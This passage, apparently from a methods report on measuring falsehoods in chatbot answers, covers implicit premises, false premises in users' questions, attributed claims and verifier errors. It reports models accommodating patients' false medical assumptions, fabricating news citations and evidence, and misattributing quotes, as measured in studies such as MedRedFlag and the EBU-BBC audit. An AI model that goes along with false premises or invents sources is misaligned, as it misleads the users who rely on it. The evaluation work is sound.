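Some ordinary colds last longer than ten days, so a verifier would reject at least the first of these, and sensible advice would count as containing a falsehood. But the advice would still make sense if the writer added "It's probably still just a cold, but it's worth checking". Annotators would also be unlikely to agree on one premise, since one might think of a sinus infection and another of asthma. For both reasons, the scorer should not extract a premise from this advice.

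Longer chains of reasoning make this mistake more likely. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) shows two machine-made reconstructions of the same argument. The short one adds that odour is a negative environmental impact. The longer one starts with the claim that odour indicates poor waste decomposition, although someone can object to a smell without having a view on how waste decomposes. Argumentation theorists call a distorted, easier-to-refute version of a speaker's claim a *straw man*. Straw men inflate the falsehood rate that a scorer reports.

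The stricter rule misses some errors. If sentence 3 had been only "If you get some, finish the course", annotators might disagree about whether its premise is that finishing prevents a relapse, prevents resistant bacteria or kills the virus. The sentence would then go unscored, even if the model produced it from the same mistake about viruses. This seems acceptable, because a reader of the shorter sentence learns nothing false about viruses.

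### False premises in the user's question

A false premise can also come from the user, as when someone asks how to get a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, *framing sycophancy* means accepting a user's possibly flawed premise instead of challenging it. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) extends this benchmark.

*MedRedFlag* draws on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where verified clinicians answer patients' questions. For each of 33,090 exchanges, GPT-5 summarised the question the patient asked and the question the doctor in effect answered. It flagged an exchange if the two questions differed and the doctor both rejected the patient's premise and didn't reasonably answer the original question. It then listed the false or unsafe assumptions the doctor had corrected. Further filtering left 1,103 questions with 1,875 such assumptions.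 A physician checked 300 flagged exchanges and found 7 that should not have been flagged.

The researchers gave 100 of these questions to five models. GPT-5 labeled each answer as "addressed" if it explicitly corrected at least one of the false assumptions, and as "accommodated" if it supplied what the patient had asked for. For the second label, GPT-5 used a yes-or-no question that physicians had written for each case. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to see a doctor in person, and an answer counts as accommodating her if it recommends ways to remove a splinter. GPT-5's labels matched physicians' labels on 93% of a sample for each measure.

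| Model | Addressed | Accommodated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |

The two percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 answers corrected an assumption and still supplied what the patient wanted. The correction could be easy to miss. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

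Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-5 still accommodated 60% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 accommodated 33% when the researchers gave them a list of each patient's false assumptions. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* similarly reports that models complied with illogical medical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them.

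But an answer can accommodate a question without containing a falsehood. GPT-5 told the woman not to remove the splinter herself if her toe was red, and then explained how to remove it. That is confusing and possibly dangerous, but the warning is correct. In another example, a man with rectal bleeding assumes he has a haemorrhoid and asks how to treat it. "Fibre helps with haemorrhoids" and "Fibre will help your haemorrhoid" both accommodate his question, but only the second presupposes that he has a haemorrhoid. Because the cause of the bleeding is unknown, a verifier should call that claim unsupported rather than false.

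*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether firmer wording makes a model more likely to go along with a false claim. The researchers worded each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge as five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was neutral. The judging model's F1 score was 0.93 against the majority verdicts of three people.

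The table shows how often three models, all with reasoning switched on, disagreed with false claims. The example claim is that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile.

| Query | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it does | 84.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Mentions having heard that it does | 79.2% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
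| Requests an article confirming it | 70.3% | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Reasoning helped somewhat. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with only 45.3% of the false claims when the user demanded a report. But with reasoning, firmer wording also raised the model's agreement with *true* claims, from 80.3% for neutral questions to 91.4% for demands. Firmer wording seems to make models agree more whether or not the claim is true.

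In the last two rows, the user wants a persuasive document, so the task changes as well as the strength of the presupposition. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreement fell by about 8 points over the first three rows and about 18 over the last two, so much of the decline may come from models' willingness to write what a user asks for.

Because the judge compares the whole answer with the false claim, this method comes closer to measuring falsehood in the answer than *MedRedFlag* does. However, subtracting the table's figures from 100% does not give a falsehood rate, because neutral answers also count as inaccurate. An answer that accepts a false premise may also contain other errors that support it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims and found fabricated evidence in about 12%. An ordinary scorer could catch this evidence because it is plainly asserted.

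**Disputed medical claims.** In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compared direct questions about 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, which asked whether there was any evidence for the claim, with questions that presupposed it, such as "How do vaccines contain microchips?" One of the researchers sorted the answers by hand. For four general-purpose models, the share of answers that denied the claim fell from 85% with direct questions to 54% with presupposing ones. The share that supported it rose from 10% to 31%, and the neutral share from 4% to 13%.

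For a falsehood rate, the rise in support is more relevant than the fall in denials, because neutral answers account for part of that fall. The test was small and covered older, mostly small open models. If each model answered each question once, every percentage is based on only 48 answers. Giving each answer a single label can also hide mixed content. For example, when asked how chelation therapy treats cancer, two models hinted that it might work and then mentioned the lack of evidence.

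### What the judges do with silence

Other measures give even less information about whether an answer repeats a false premise or ignores it. A judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets the score at 1 if the answer challenges the premise, explicitly or implicitly, and at 0 if it continues as though the premise were true, with no code for an answer that does neither. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 on which ignoring a false premise and reinforcing it both score 1.

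| Measure | What it records | An answer that says nothing about the premise |
|---|---|---|
| *MedRedFlag*, "addressed" | Explicit correction | Fails |
| *MedRedFlag*, "accommodated" | Whether the answer supplies what the patient asked for | Fails if it supplies it |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Agreement with the claim | Inaccurate if the judge calls it neutral |
| Jia and colleagues | Denial or support of the claim | Neutral, unless it implies support |
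| Judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* | Challenge to the premise | No separate code |
| Wang and colleagues | Quality of the correction | Lowest score |

### When silence counts as a falsehood

An answer can convey a false premise without mentioning it. If a user asks "How quickly do antibiotics clear up a cold?" and the model replies "Within two days", the reply makes sense only when combined with the question. The extractor should therefore write "Antibiotics clear up a cold within two days", and the scorer should count it as false. The same applies to a bare "Yes" and to any explanation of how vaccines contain microchips that accepts the premise.

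Other cases depend on what the model recommends. Here are three possible replies to the user who wants to know how to get antibiotics for a cold:

- "Remind her how quickly antibiotics clear up a cold." This presupposes the false claim, so it counts as a falsehood.
- "Book a longer appointment and describe your symptoms clearly." This conveys nothing false, but it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. An evaluator should record that as a separate failure.
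- "Antibiotics don't work on colds, so ask her what would ease your symptoms." This corrects the mistake and counts as neither.

The advice about the appointment is not a falsehood because it only helps with a goal the user already had. It might still get the user a prescription even if antibiotics were useless. But if the user asked only what to do about a cold, "Ask your doctor for antibiotics" is the model's own recommendation, and it makes sense only if antibiotics work on colds.

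*MedRedFlag* would count even this answer as going along with the false assumption, since patients may come away more convinced of it. That is a good reason to measure the failure and report it prominently. But a fact-checker could find no false claim in the advice about the appointment, and counting the answer in a falsehood rate would mix errors in what the model wrote with a judgement about what it should have added.

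Leaving a user's false belief uncorrected is not always a failure. If a user writes "Antibiotics cured my cold, so I'm having friends over. What soup should I make?", a recipe doesn't depend on the false belief or help the user act on it. An evaluator might make an exception for a serious danger. For example, a user who mentions doubling their dose of a medicine needs a warning, even if they only asked about soup.

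The rate of uncorrected premises should be calculated only over questions that contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real chatbot questions and found a false premise in about 13% of them, so a failure that is common among such questions could look rare across all answers. The evaluator should also include questions with true premises, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by "correcting" every premise. Automatic methods for detecting false premises already reject many true ones.

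## Scoring "some experts argue" and other attributed claims

The sentence "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days" contains an explicit false claim, so a scorer doesn't have to reconstruct it, as they would the premise behind a piece of advice. But the sentence attributes the claim to others. Most extractors, including Claimify, keep that attribution, so the claim itself goes unchecked.

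An attributed claim can be wrong because the source never said it or because the claim itself is false, and either error can occur without the other. How much each error should count depends partly on whether the model's answer endorses the claim, leaves it open or rejects it.

### Did the source say it?

Evidence for what a person was talking about can be mistaken for evidence that they said it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) compares two fact-checking systems on a remark that Amy Coney Barrett, a US Supreme Court justice, supposedly made at her confirmation hearing, that she had no notes because she has seven children and is used to stupid questions. One system accepted the quotation after finding that Barrett had held up a blank notepad. The other, whose instructions were based on the guidelines of the news agency AFP, found the same evidence about the notepad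 but no record of the words, and correctly rejected the quotation.

The reverse mistake is to treat proof that someone made a claim as proof that the claim is true. The system with the AFP instructions avoided this too. It found a 2020 speech in which Nigeria's president said 52% of the population lived in urban areas, but didn't accept the speech as evidence for the figure. It was then too strict, and called the figure unproven even though other sources put the share at 53–54%.

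Language models can also invent the source. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 12 political statements, told them which were true, and asked them to prove or disprove each one with headlines from ten named news outlets. They ran every statement 160 times and looked up the headlines in a news search service. Among citations with both a headline and an outlet, the search found no similar headline for 3,990 of 4,096 from ChatGPT (97%), 322 of 344 from Gemini (94%) and 1,795 of 1,805 from Claude (99%).

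The search covered only the top ten results, so it may have missed some real articles. The models were old and small (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and the prompt supplied no articles, so the percentages don't apply to a current chatbot that searches the web. But the experiment shows why the two questions need separate answers. The models were told which statements to disprove, so they could reach the right verdict and still cite an article that never existed.

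The main evidence on chatbots as the public uses them is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's wording or attribution.

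The 31% includes answers with no links or irrelevant ones, as well as answers with a false attribution. Gemini accounts for much of it. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three chatbots averaged about 18%. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the journalists noticed phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to some other outlet or no link. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. Each one began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without actually using its content.

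Two reports from 2026 offer similar evidence, but neither gives a rate of false attribution. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication found serious sourcing problems in 27% of answers. That figure appears to average only ChatGPT and Perplexity, because the only result given for Gemini is that it provided no sources. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested eight models on the US midterm elections and found that they attributed false statements to candidates, officials and observers "hundreds of times". This count can't be converted to a percentage because the news agency that released the findings didn't give the number of questions.

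Readers are unlikely to catch these errors themselves. In a survey of 27 countries and territories, only 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

### Does the answer stand behind the claim?

A scorer can quickly test whether a writer endorses an attributed claim by adding a denial. "According to some doctors, antibiotics shorten a cold, but they don't" is consistent, so "according to" doesn't commit the writer to the claim. "As some doctors have pointed out, antibiotics shorten a cold, but they don't" contradicts itself, because "point out", like "recognise", is factive (it presupposes that the claim is true), and "as" introduces a claim that the writer is making too.

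Gemini used the same verb in an answer about Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. In the EBU's translation, it wrote that many commentators, including the Swedish broadcaster SVT, "point out" that he is gradually dismantling liberal democracy. SVT objected that it had not criticised Orbán. The verb also presented the criticism as correct.

The rest of an answer can show whether it endorses an attributed claim when the sentence containing the claim doesn't. "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold" leaves open whether the claim is true. If the next sentence is "So ask your doctor for some", the answer is using the claim as a reason to act, and the advice would make no sense if "but they don't" were added to the claim. A rejection may also come several sentences later. Whoever labels endorsement therefore needs the whole answer, and an extractor that works through one sentence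 at a time with a little context will sometimes mislabel it.

Where people disagree about how strongly an answer commits to a claim, an evaluator can have several raters score it on de Marneffe and colleagues' scale from −3 to +3. The evaluator could count an average above 1 as endorsement, one below −1 as rejection, and anything in between as undecided. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the evaluator should publish them and check whether moving them changes the result.

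An answer that omits the source fully endorses the claim. For example, Copilot stated that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. A scorer should treat the sentence like any other plain assertion and check whether the tariffs were equivalent.

The EBU's journalists rated this kind of problem separately from sourcing. They judged whether each answer clearly distinguished fact from opinion and credited opinions to the right people. They found a significant problem in 6% of answers. The rate was similar across the four chatbots, at 6% to 8%, but ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because the journalists applied the criterion differently. In the BBC's own data, the rate fell from 12% in answers from December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025.

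That 6% combines two mistakes, stating an opinion as fact and crediting it to the wrong person, which a scorer has to treat differently. Newer studies don't separate them either. Markowska gives no figure for telling opinion from fact. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, includes this distinction among the criteria for its chatbot benchmark, but the first results, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, mention only inconsistencies in how openly the models credited claims to sources.

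An attribution can also disappear after the conversation ends. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that products that store memories for AI systems turned hedged hearsay into plain statements of fact.

### The decision table

The evaluator first extracts the whole attributed statement, such as "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days", and checks whether it is true. If the answer endorses the claim attributed to the experts, the evaluator also checks that claim. If the answer rejects it, the evaluator checks the opposite claim instead, since that is what the answer asserts. The table shows how many falsehoods the evaluator counts in each case.

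| Did the source say it? | Is it true? | Answer endorses it | Answer leaves it open | Answer rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | None in the report | One: the rejection |
| Yes | No | One: the content | None in the report | None |
| No | Yes | One: the report | One: the report | Two: the report and the rejection |
| No | No | Two: the report and the content | One: the report | One: the report |

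If an answer attributes a claim to someone without endorsing or rejecting it, the evaluator's policy determines whether the attribution contains any further error. The three main options come later in this section.

An answer can attribute a true claim to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The journalist who rated the answer objected to the source, not the finding. If the finding is correct, the answer's only falsehood is the attribution to ZDF.

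Sentence 2 of the antibiotics answer attributes to experts the claim that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days. A verifier could probably find a couple of experts who argue this, so suppose that the attribution is true. The claim itself is false. Sentence 2 alone would not settle whether the answer endorses the claim, but sentence 1 takes for granted that antibiotics clear up a cold quickly. Adding "but antibiotics don't shorten colds" to sentence 2 would contradict sentence 1, so the answer as a whole endorses the claim, and the scorer should count one falsehood. The verdict is the same even if sentence 1 commits the answer only to a quicker recovery and not to exactly three days, because that weaker claim is also false.

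**"As researchers have shown, antibiotics shorten a cold by three days."** An answer containing this sentence endorses the claim about antibiotics, whatever the surrounding text says. If the extractor records the attribution as "Researchers have shown that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days", the verifier will reject it simply because the content is false, and the scorer will count one mistake twice. The extractor should replace the factive verb "shown" with a neutral one, as in "Researchers have reported that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days." The original sentence then contains one mistake if such a report exists, and two separate mistakes if the model made the report up.

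**A false claim quoted to correct it.** In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done it. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Gemini replied that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign. The answer attributes the false claim correctly and rejects it, so under the table it counts as zero falsehoods.

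A scorer that deleted attributions would extract "Ukraine bombed the monastery" from Gemini's reply and count it as false. NPR and the company NewsGuard asked the chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. It is hard to debunk a story without mentioning it, so this scorer could mark many of the best answers as false.

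### Why unnamed sources are hard

A verifier can rarely give a clear "false" to the claim that "some experts argue" something, because the phrase names nobody to look up. If the answer credited the claim to Clair Barnes, the verifier could check what she said. Experts who hold the view may exist even if a search finds none. Two such experts are enough to make the attribution true, and a profession with millions of members will include someone who argues for almost any view.

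Yet the sentence also suggests that experts are divided, since writers don't usually mention a view that almost nobody in a field holds. A writer can cancel this implicature by adding "though nearly all their colleagues disagree".

An attribution can mislead even when the attributed claim is true. "Some experts argue that smoking causes lung cancer" is a true report of a true claim, but a reader who knew nothing about smoking would conclude that the question was open. "Many experts" instead implies a sizeable group, and "experts say", with no number, suggests that the field generally agrees.

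The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a list of failures that accompanies the study, has separate entries for overly vague attribution and for false balance or consensus. In one example of vague attribution, Gemini wrote that, according to "many experts" and a German news programme, nobody can completely halt climate change any more. Gemini named only a few organisations and didn't link any view to a particular person.

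Vague attributions can also form chains. Gemini attributed one claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article. A verifier that stopped at Wikipedia would find Gemini's attribution accurate without learning who made the claim.

Unnamed sources are too common in news writing for a scorer to treat them as errors in themselves. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labelled 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles and found that 35% of the sources in them were unnamed. Some of these can still be traced. For example, a verifier could search for the year and topic in "A 2013 study found that peppermint oil has potent antiseptic properties". But for 19% of the unnamed sources, the annotators couldn't identify even the type of source.

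Their labelling scheme is a good starting point for anyone who has to score attributions. Annotators mark each factual claim and whether it appeals to a source. For each source they record:

- whether the text names it
- what type it is: an active participant, witness, official, expert, expert document, news report or piece of direct evidence
- any credentials the text gives for it, such as a job title

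They also record whether the text quotes the source directly or paraphrases it. Two annotators agreed closely on which words named a source (a kappa of 0.88) and a little less on which words made up a sourced claim (0.70). Mor-Lan and colleagues added the label for named and unnamed sources later, so it has no agreement figure.

FactAppeal also separates citing someone as an authority from reporting that they spoke. When a journalist reports Elon Musk saying that his Starship rocket will one day land on Mars, the annotators treat the sentence as a fact about Musk, because the journalist isn't using his word as evidence. This distinction overlaps with endorsement but isn't the same, since a writer can cite an expert as evidence and then disagree. FactAppeal has no label for that case, so an evaluator who adopts the scheme would need to add a label for whether the answer endorses, leaves open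 or rejects the content.

Wikipedia's editors call phrases such as "some people say" weasel words, and add tags asking who the people are. In 2009 the computational linguists Viola Ganter and Michael Strube used these tags as data for detecting such phrases automatically. They noticed some typical forms, including vague numbers ("some people") and constructions with no source ("it is believed"). A year later, a competition at the language-processing conference CoNLL included detecting uncertain sentences in Wikipedia articles. Such a detector can find sentences for a scorer to examine, but it can't determine whether "some experts" refers to a real scientific dispute or to two people with fringe views.

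### Three policies for claims that the answer leaves open

One approach is to check only whether the source made the attributed claim, not whether the claim is true. This works well for a summary, where the reader wants to know what a document contains. Used as a general rule, it lets a model state any falsehood that at least two experts believe, as long as the model attributes it to them.

**The evaluator treats an attributed claim as the answer's own unless the answer distances itself from it.** This rule catches the antibiotics claim even without sentence 1, and it doesn't require the evaluator to judge what experts think. But it also counts an error when an answer only reports, accurately, what someone else believed.

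**The claim to score is what the sentence implies about expert opinion.** The extractor writes this out, for example as "A substantial share of medical experts think that antibiotics shorten a cold." The verifier compares it with clinical guidelines, reviews of the evidence or surveys of specialists. The example claim is false, so the scorer counts an error about what experts think, not about antibiotics.

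The table applies the three policies to six statements, assuming that nothing else in the answer affects them.

| Statement | Speech report only | Content unless distanced | Suggested expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold." | No error | Error | Error |
| "A few doctors argue that antibiotics shorten a cold, but nearly all reject this." | No error | No error | No error |
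| "Some experts argue that smoking causes lung cancer." | No error | No error | Error |
| "Some researchers argue that zinc shortens a cold, and others doubt it." | No error | Undecided | No error |
| "In the 1840s, many doctors argued that bad air caused cholera." | No error | Error | No error |
| "The leaflet you sent says that antibiotics shorten a cold." | No error | Error | No error |

### The legal rule against repeating a falsehood

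The second policy resembles an old rule in defamation law called the *repetition rule*, which treats a second-hand statement the same as a direct one, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd*. "Someone told me" generally doesn't protect a publisher in English law, just as "in my opinion" did not protect the newspaper in *Milkovich*. A newspaper that wants to defend an allegation as true has to prove the allegation itself, and Press Gazette's *Second-hand allegations and the defence of justification* (2004) warns journalists that proving someone made it is not enough. Fagan's *On making, reporting, and repeating defamatory statements* discusses a similar general rule in South African law and its exceptions.

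Adding "alleged" or "claimed" doesn't usually help either. One reason, given in JaffaLaw's *One-all at half-time in Mike Ashley v Times Newspapers Ltd*, is that a publisher that repeats an accusation often gives it more credibility and a wider audience. This applies to chatbots too, since a reader who would ignore a stranger's theory about antibiotics may take it more seriously when a chatbot presents it as the view of some experts.

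Courts use the rule to help decide what a publication means to its readers, but *Case Law Brown v Bower* (Foubister, 2017) explains that this isn't a mechanical exercise. There is also an exception for *reportage*, the neutral reporting of a dispute. In the leading case, *Roberts v Gable* (2007), the political magazine *Searchlight* had repeated defamatory allegations made by members of the British National Party during a row within the party. The Court of Appeal held that the article was protected, as LCCSA's *'Reportage' flowers in BNP case* (2007) reports. Lord Justice Ward described reportage as covering attributed allegations from both sides of a political dispute, which the reporter neither adopts nor embellishes. Since then, the Defamation Act 2013 has given some statutory protection to accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute.

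Gale (2015) points out in *Qualified privilege in defamation and the evolution of the doctrine of reportage* that neutrality matters more in reportage than in the broader public-interest defence from which it grew. Neutrality is also a useful condition for evaluators. "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold" wouldn't meet it, because the sentence gives only one side and doesn't identify the experts.

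The exception applies even though neutral reports can do harm. In a case that Press Gazette describes, the Court of Appeal refused to revise the repetition rule because it would be a fiction to say that reportage can't damage a reputation. The court treated the harm and the publisher's defence as separate matters. An evaluator can similarly record that an answer passed on a false claim without counting the answer as false.

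The analogy to defamation law has limits. Defamation law protects the reputations of particular people, and a false claim about antibiotics defames nobody. The reportage exception exists because the public has an interest in knowing what the parties to a dispute say about each other, even before anyone can establish who is right. Readers have much less need for a neutral account of both sides when a medical question is settled.

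### Do the stricter policies punish fair reporting?

A model that describes a debate has to report other people's views, and some of them will be false. If each false view counts as an error, the safest course is to leave debates out or attach a disclaimer to every sentence about them. Users who ask what economists think about a tax, or why some parents distrust a vaccine, would then get worse answers.

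This objection largely holds against the second policy. As the table shows, that policy counts errors in an accurate sentence about the history of cholera and in an accurate summary of a leaflet. The problem is worse in a scorer that, like VeriScore, merges undecided claims with contradicted ones. Under this policy, such a scorer would count two unsupported claims in "Some researchers argue that zinc shortens a cold, and others doubt it", one for each side, although the sentence describes the debate fairly.

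An evaluator could amend the second policy to treat the past tense, a request for a summary and a balanced account as forms of distancing. Including balanced accounts creates a new problem, because "Some doctors say antibiotics shorten a cold, and others say they don't" is balanced but badly misleading. To distinguish this sentence from the one about zinc, the evaluator has to know how medical opinion is actually divided on antibiotics and on zinc, which is what the third policy checks.

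The third policy counts an error only when the answer misrepresents the debate, so a fair report passes even if one side turns out to be wrong. An answer can also mention a minority view without penalty, as long as it labels the view as such. Readers benefit if the policy encourages models to add "though most specialists disagree" where that is true.

The policy is limited by the evidence about what experts think. Clinical guidelines give a fair idea of what doctors think about antibiotics and colds, but on many questions nobody has surveyed the experts, so the verifier will have to return "undecided". People may also interpret "some experts" differently. Before using the policy, an evaluator should show several people a sample of answers and ask them to estimate, from the wording, roughly what share of experts hold the view. If most readers of the antibiotics sentence say "hardly any", the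 sentence doesn't suggest a dispute and there is nothing to score. If they say "about half", the extractor can record that as the claim.

The best choice therefore depends on the attribution's role in the answer. When the user has asked what a particular person or document says, the evaluator should check only whether the answer reports this accurately. When the answer credits a claim to experts, researchers or studies in general without endorsing or rejecting it, the evaluator should check whether such sources make the claim and whether the answer gives an accurate impression of expert opinion. The evaluator should tally false claims that the answer neither endorses nor rejects separately, as falsehoods passed on. Someone who prefers the second policy can add that tally to the other falsehoods, leaving out any claim for which the scorer has already counted an error about expert opinion.

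## Checking the extracted propositions against evidence

Once an extractor has written out an embedded claim, such as "Antibiotics clear up a cold quickly", a verifier can check it in much the same way as a plain one. It compares the claim with evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- *supported*, if the evidence states or implies the claim
- *contradicted*, if the evidence and the claim can't both be true
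- *undecided*, if the evidence doesn't settle the matter

This claim is easy to check, because health services often tell patients that antibiotics don't work on colds. Many other embedded claims are harder to check. A writer who takes something for granted usually expects readers to accept it without being told, and people who write reference works expect the same, so they may not state it.

### When sources don't mention the claim

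Before building their program for finding presuppositions in search questions, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues looked at 100 questions that a given Wikipedia page couldn't answer. One was about where the film *How to Make an American Quilt* takes place. The assumption that the film takes place somewhere is obviously true, but a verifier that used only the page would have found no evidence for it.

False claims that something exists cause the opposite problem. Another question asked for the stock symbol of Mars, the chocolate maker. Mars has no symbol because its shares aren't publicly traded, but sources rarely list what a company doesn't have. Searching for the symbol therefore turns up nothing, but searching for who owns Mars shows that the company is privately held.

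The same approach works for "I'd ask your doctor about the new antibiotic for colds." Nobody has written a page about this drug, but any page explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses rules it out. If no such fact is available, the verifier can look for a source that would mention the thing if it existed. A drug's absence from a complete register of licensed medicines is good evidence that it isn't licensed, but its absence from ten search results isn't good evidence of that.

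### An early system for checking presuppositions

Kim and colleagues' system, published in 2021, generated the presuppositions of a question from templates, checked each against a Wikipedia page, and explained any failed check to the user. Given "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", it would generate "Some linguist invented the lightbulb", fail to verify this, and reply that the question was unanswerable for that reason.

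To test the checking step, two of the researchers labelled whether each of 462 presuppositions could be verified from the linked page. Their kappa was 0.658, so they sometimes disagreed about what a page implied, even though they had agreed on a definition. The best automatic verifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. Its advantage is clearer in macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight, where it scored 0.60 compared with 0.44.

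One of the researchers' ideas is still useful. They extracted the presuppositions of the Wikipedia page's own sentences and added them to the evidence. For example, a page that mentions "the film's setting in California" presupposes that the film has a setting without stating it. Adding these presuppositions raised one verifier's macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.59.

Kim and colleagues worded their system's explanations as "we could not verify that" rather than "it is false that" because another document might have supported the presupposition. For the same reason, a falsehood rate should not count a proposition as false merely because it could not be verified.

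### False alarms

Later systems often ignored this distinction. In the August 2026 study that also produced the 13% estimate for real chatbot questions, Wang and colleagues found that methods for catching false premises tend to make models worse at answering ordinary questions. To rule out extraction errors, they gave several checkers presuppositions that people had written out correctly, and they traced the problem to the checking step.

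The presuppositions came from two benchmarks. Cancer-Myth contains patient questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked. Syn-QA² contains questions built from a database, some with the names swapped, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

| Checker and evidence | Cancer-Myth: false ones rejected | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted | Syn-QA²: false ones rejected | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted |
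|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all supplied documents | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all supplied documents | 100% | 7% | 97% | 9% |

The scores in the columns for false presuppositions are very high, but a checker that always answered "false" would score 100% on them. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected more than two thirds of the true presuppositions about cancer. Letting it reason first lowered the share it accepted to 21%.

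Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject any claim they can't prove. The prompt probably contributes, because it allows only "true" or "false" as an answer, even when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. Missing evidence may also explain why Gemini did much better on Syn-QA². Wikipedia usually includes the name of a famous writer's mother, but it may not include the everyday assumptions behind a patient's question.

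Rejecting true claims can greatly inflate a falsehood rate. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 embedded claims, 10 of them false. A checker with the error rates Gemini had on Cancer-Myth when using web search would catch nearly all 10, but it would also reject about 62 of the 90 true claims. The evaluator would report a falsehood rate of 72% instead of 10%. Even with the better results on Syn-QA², the reported rate would be about 31%. An evaluator who knows these error rates can partly correct for them, but the correction becomes unreliable when most of the claims marked false are true.

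Question answering suffers in a similar way. Wang and colleagues scored answers to questions with false and true premises from 1 to 5, then weighted the two averages by how common such questions are:

$$V = 0.13\,V_{\text{false premise}} + 0.87\,V_{\text{true premise}}.$$

On this measure, simply asking the model the question worked best. The worst method was to ask a model whether the question contained a false assumption and use the verdict to shape the answer. This method detected many false premises but also "corrected" too many true ones.

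But models often go along with a false premise when they are answering a question, as they did in *MedRedFlag*. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that a Llama model went along with false presuppositions in 50% of cases and a Mistral model in 92%. The same model can therefore accept false premises when answering questions and reject true ones when checking them. Evaluators can't tell from a model's answers whether it will be a good verifier, so they should test it on both true and false embedded claims.

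### Questions that assume the answer

Some verifiers turn an extracted claim into questions before checking the evidence. These questions can embed the claim again as a presupposition, which undoes the extraction. For example, to check "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928", a verifier might generate the question "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" That question presupposes that there were Oscars in 1928 and that a Bollywood film won one, but the first ceremony was in 1929.

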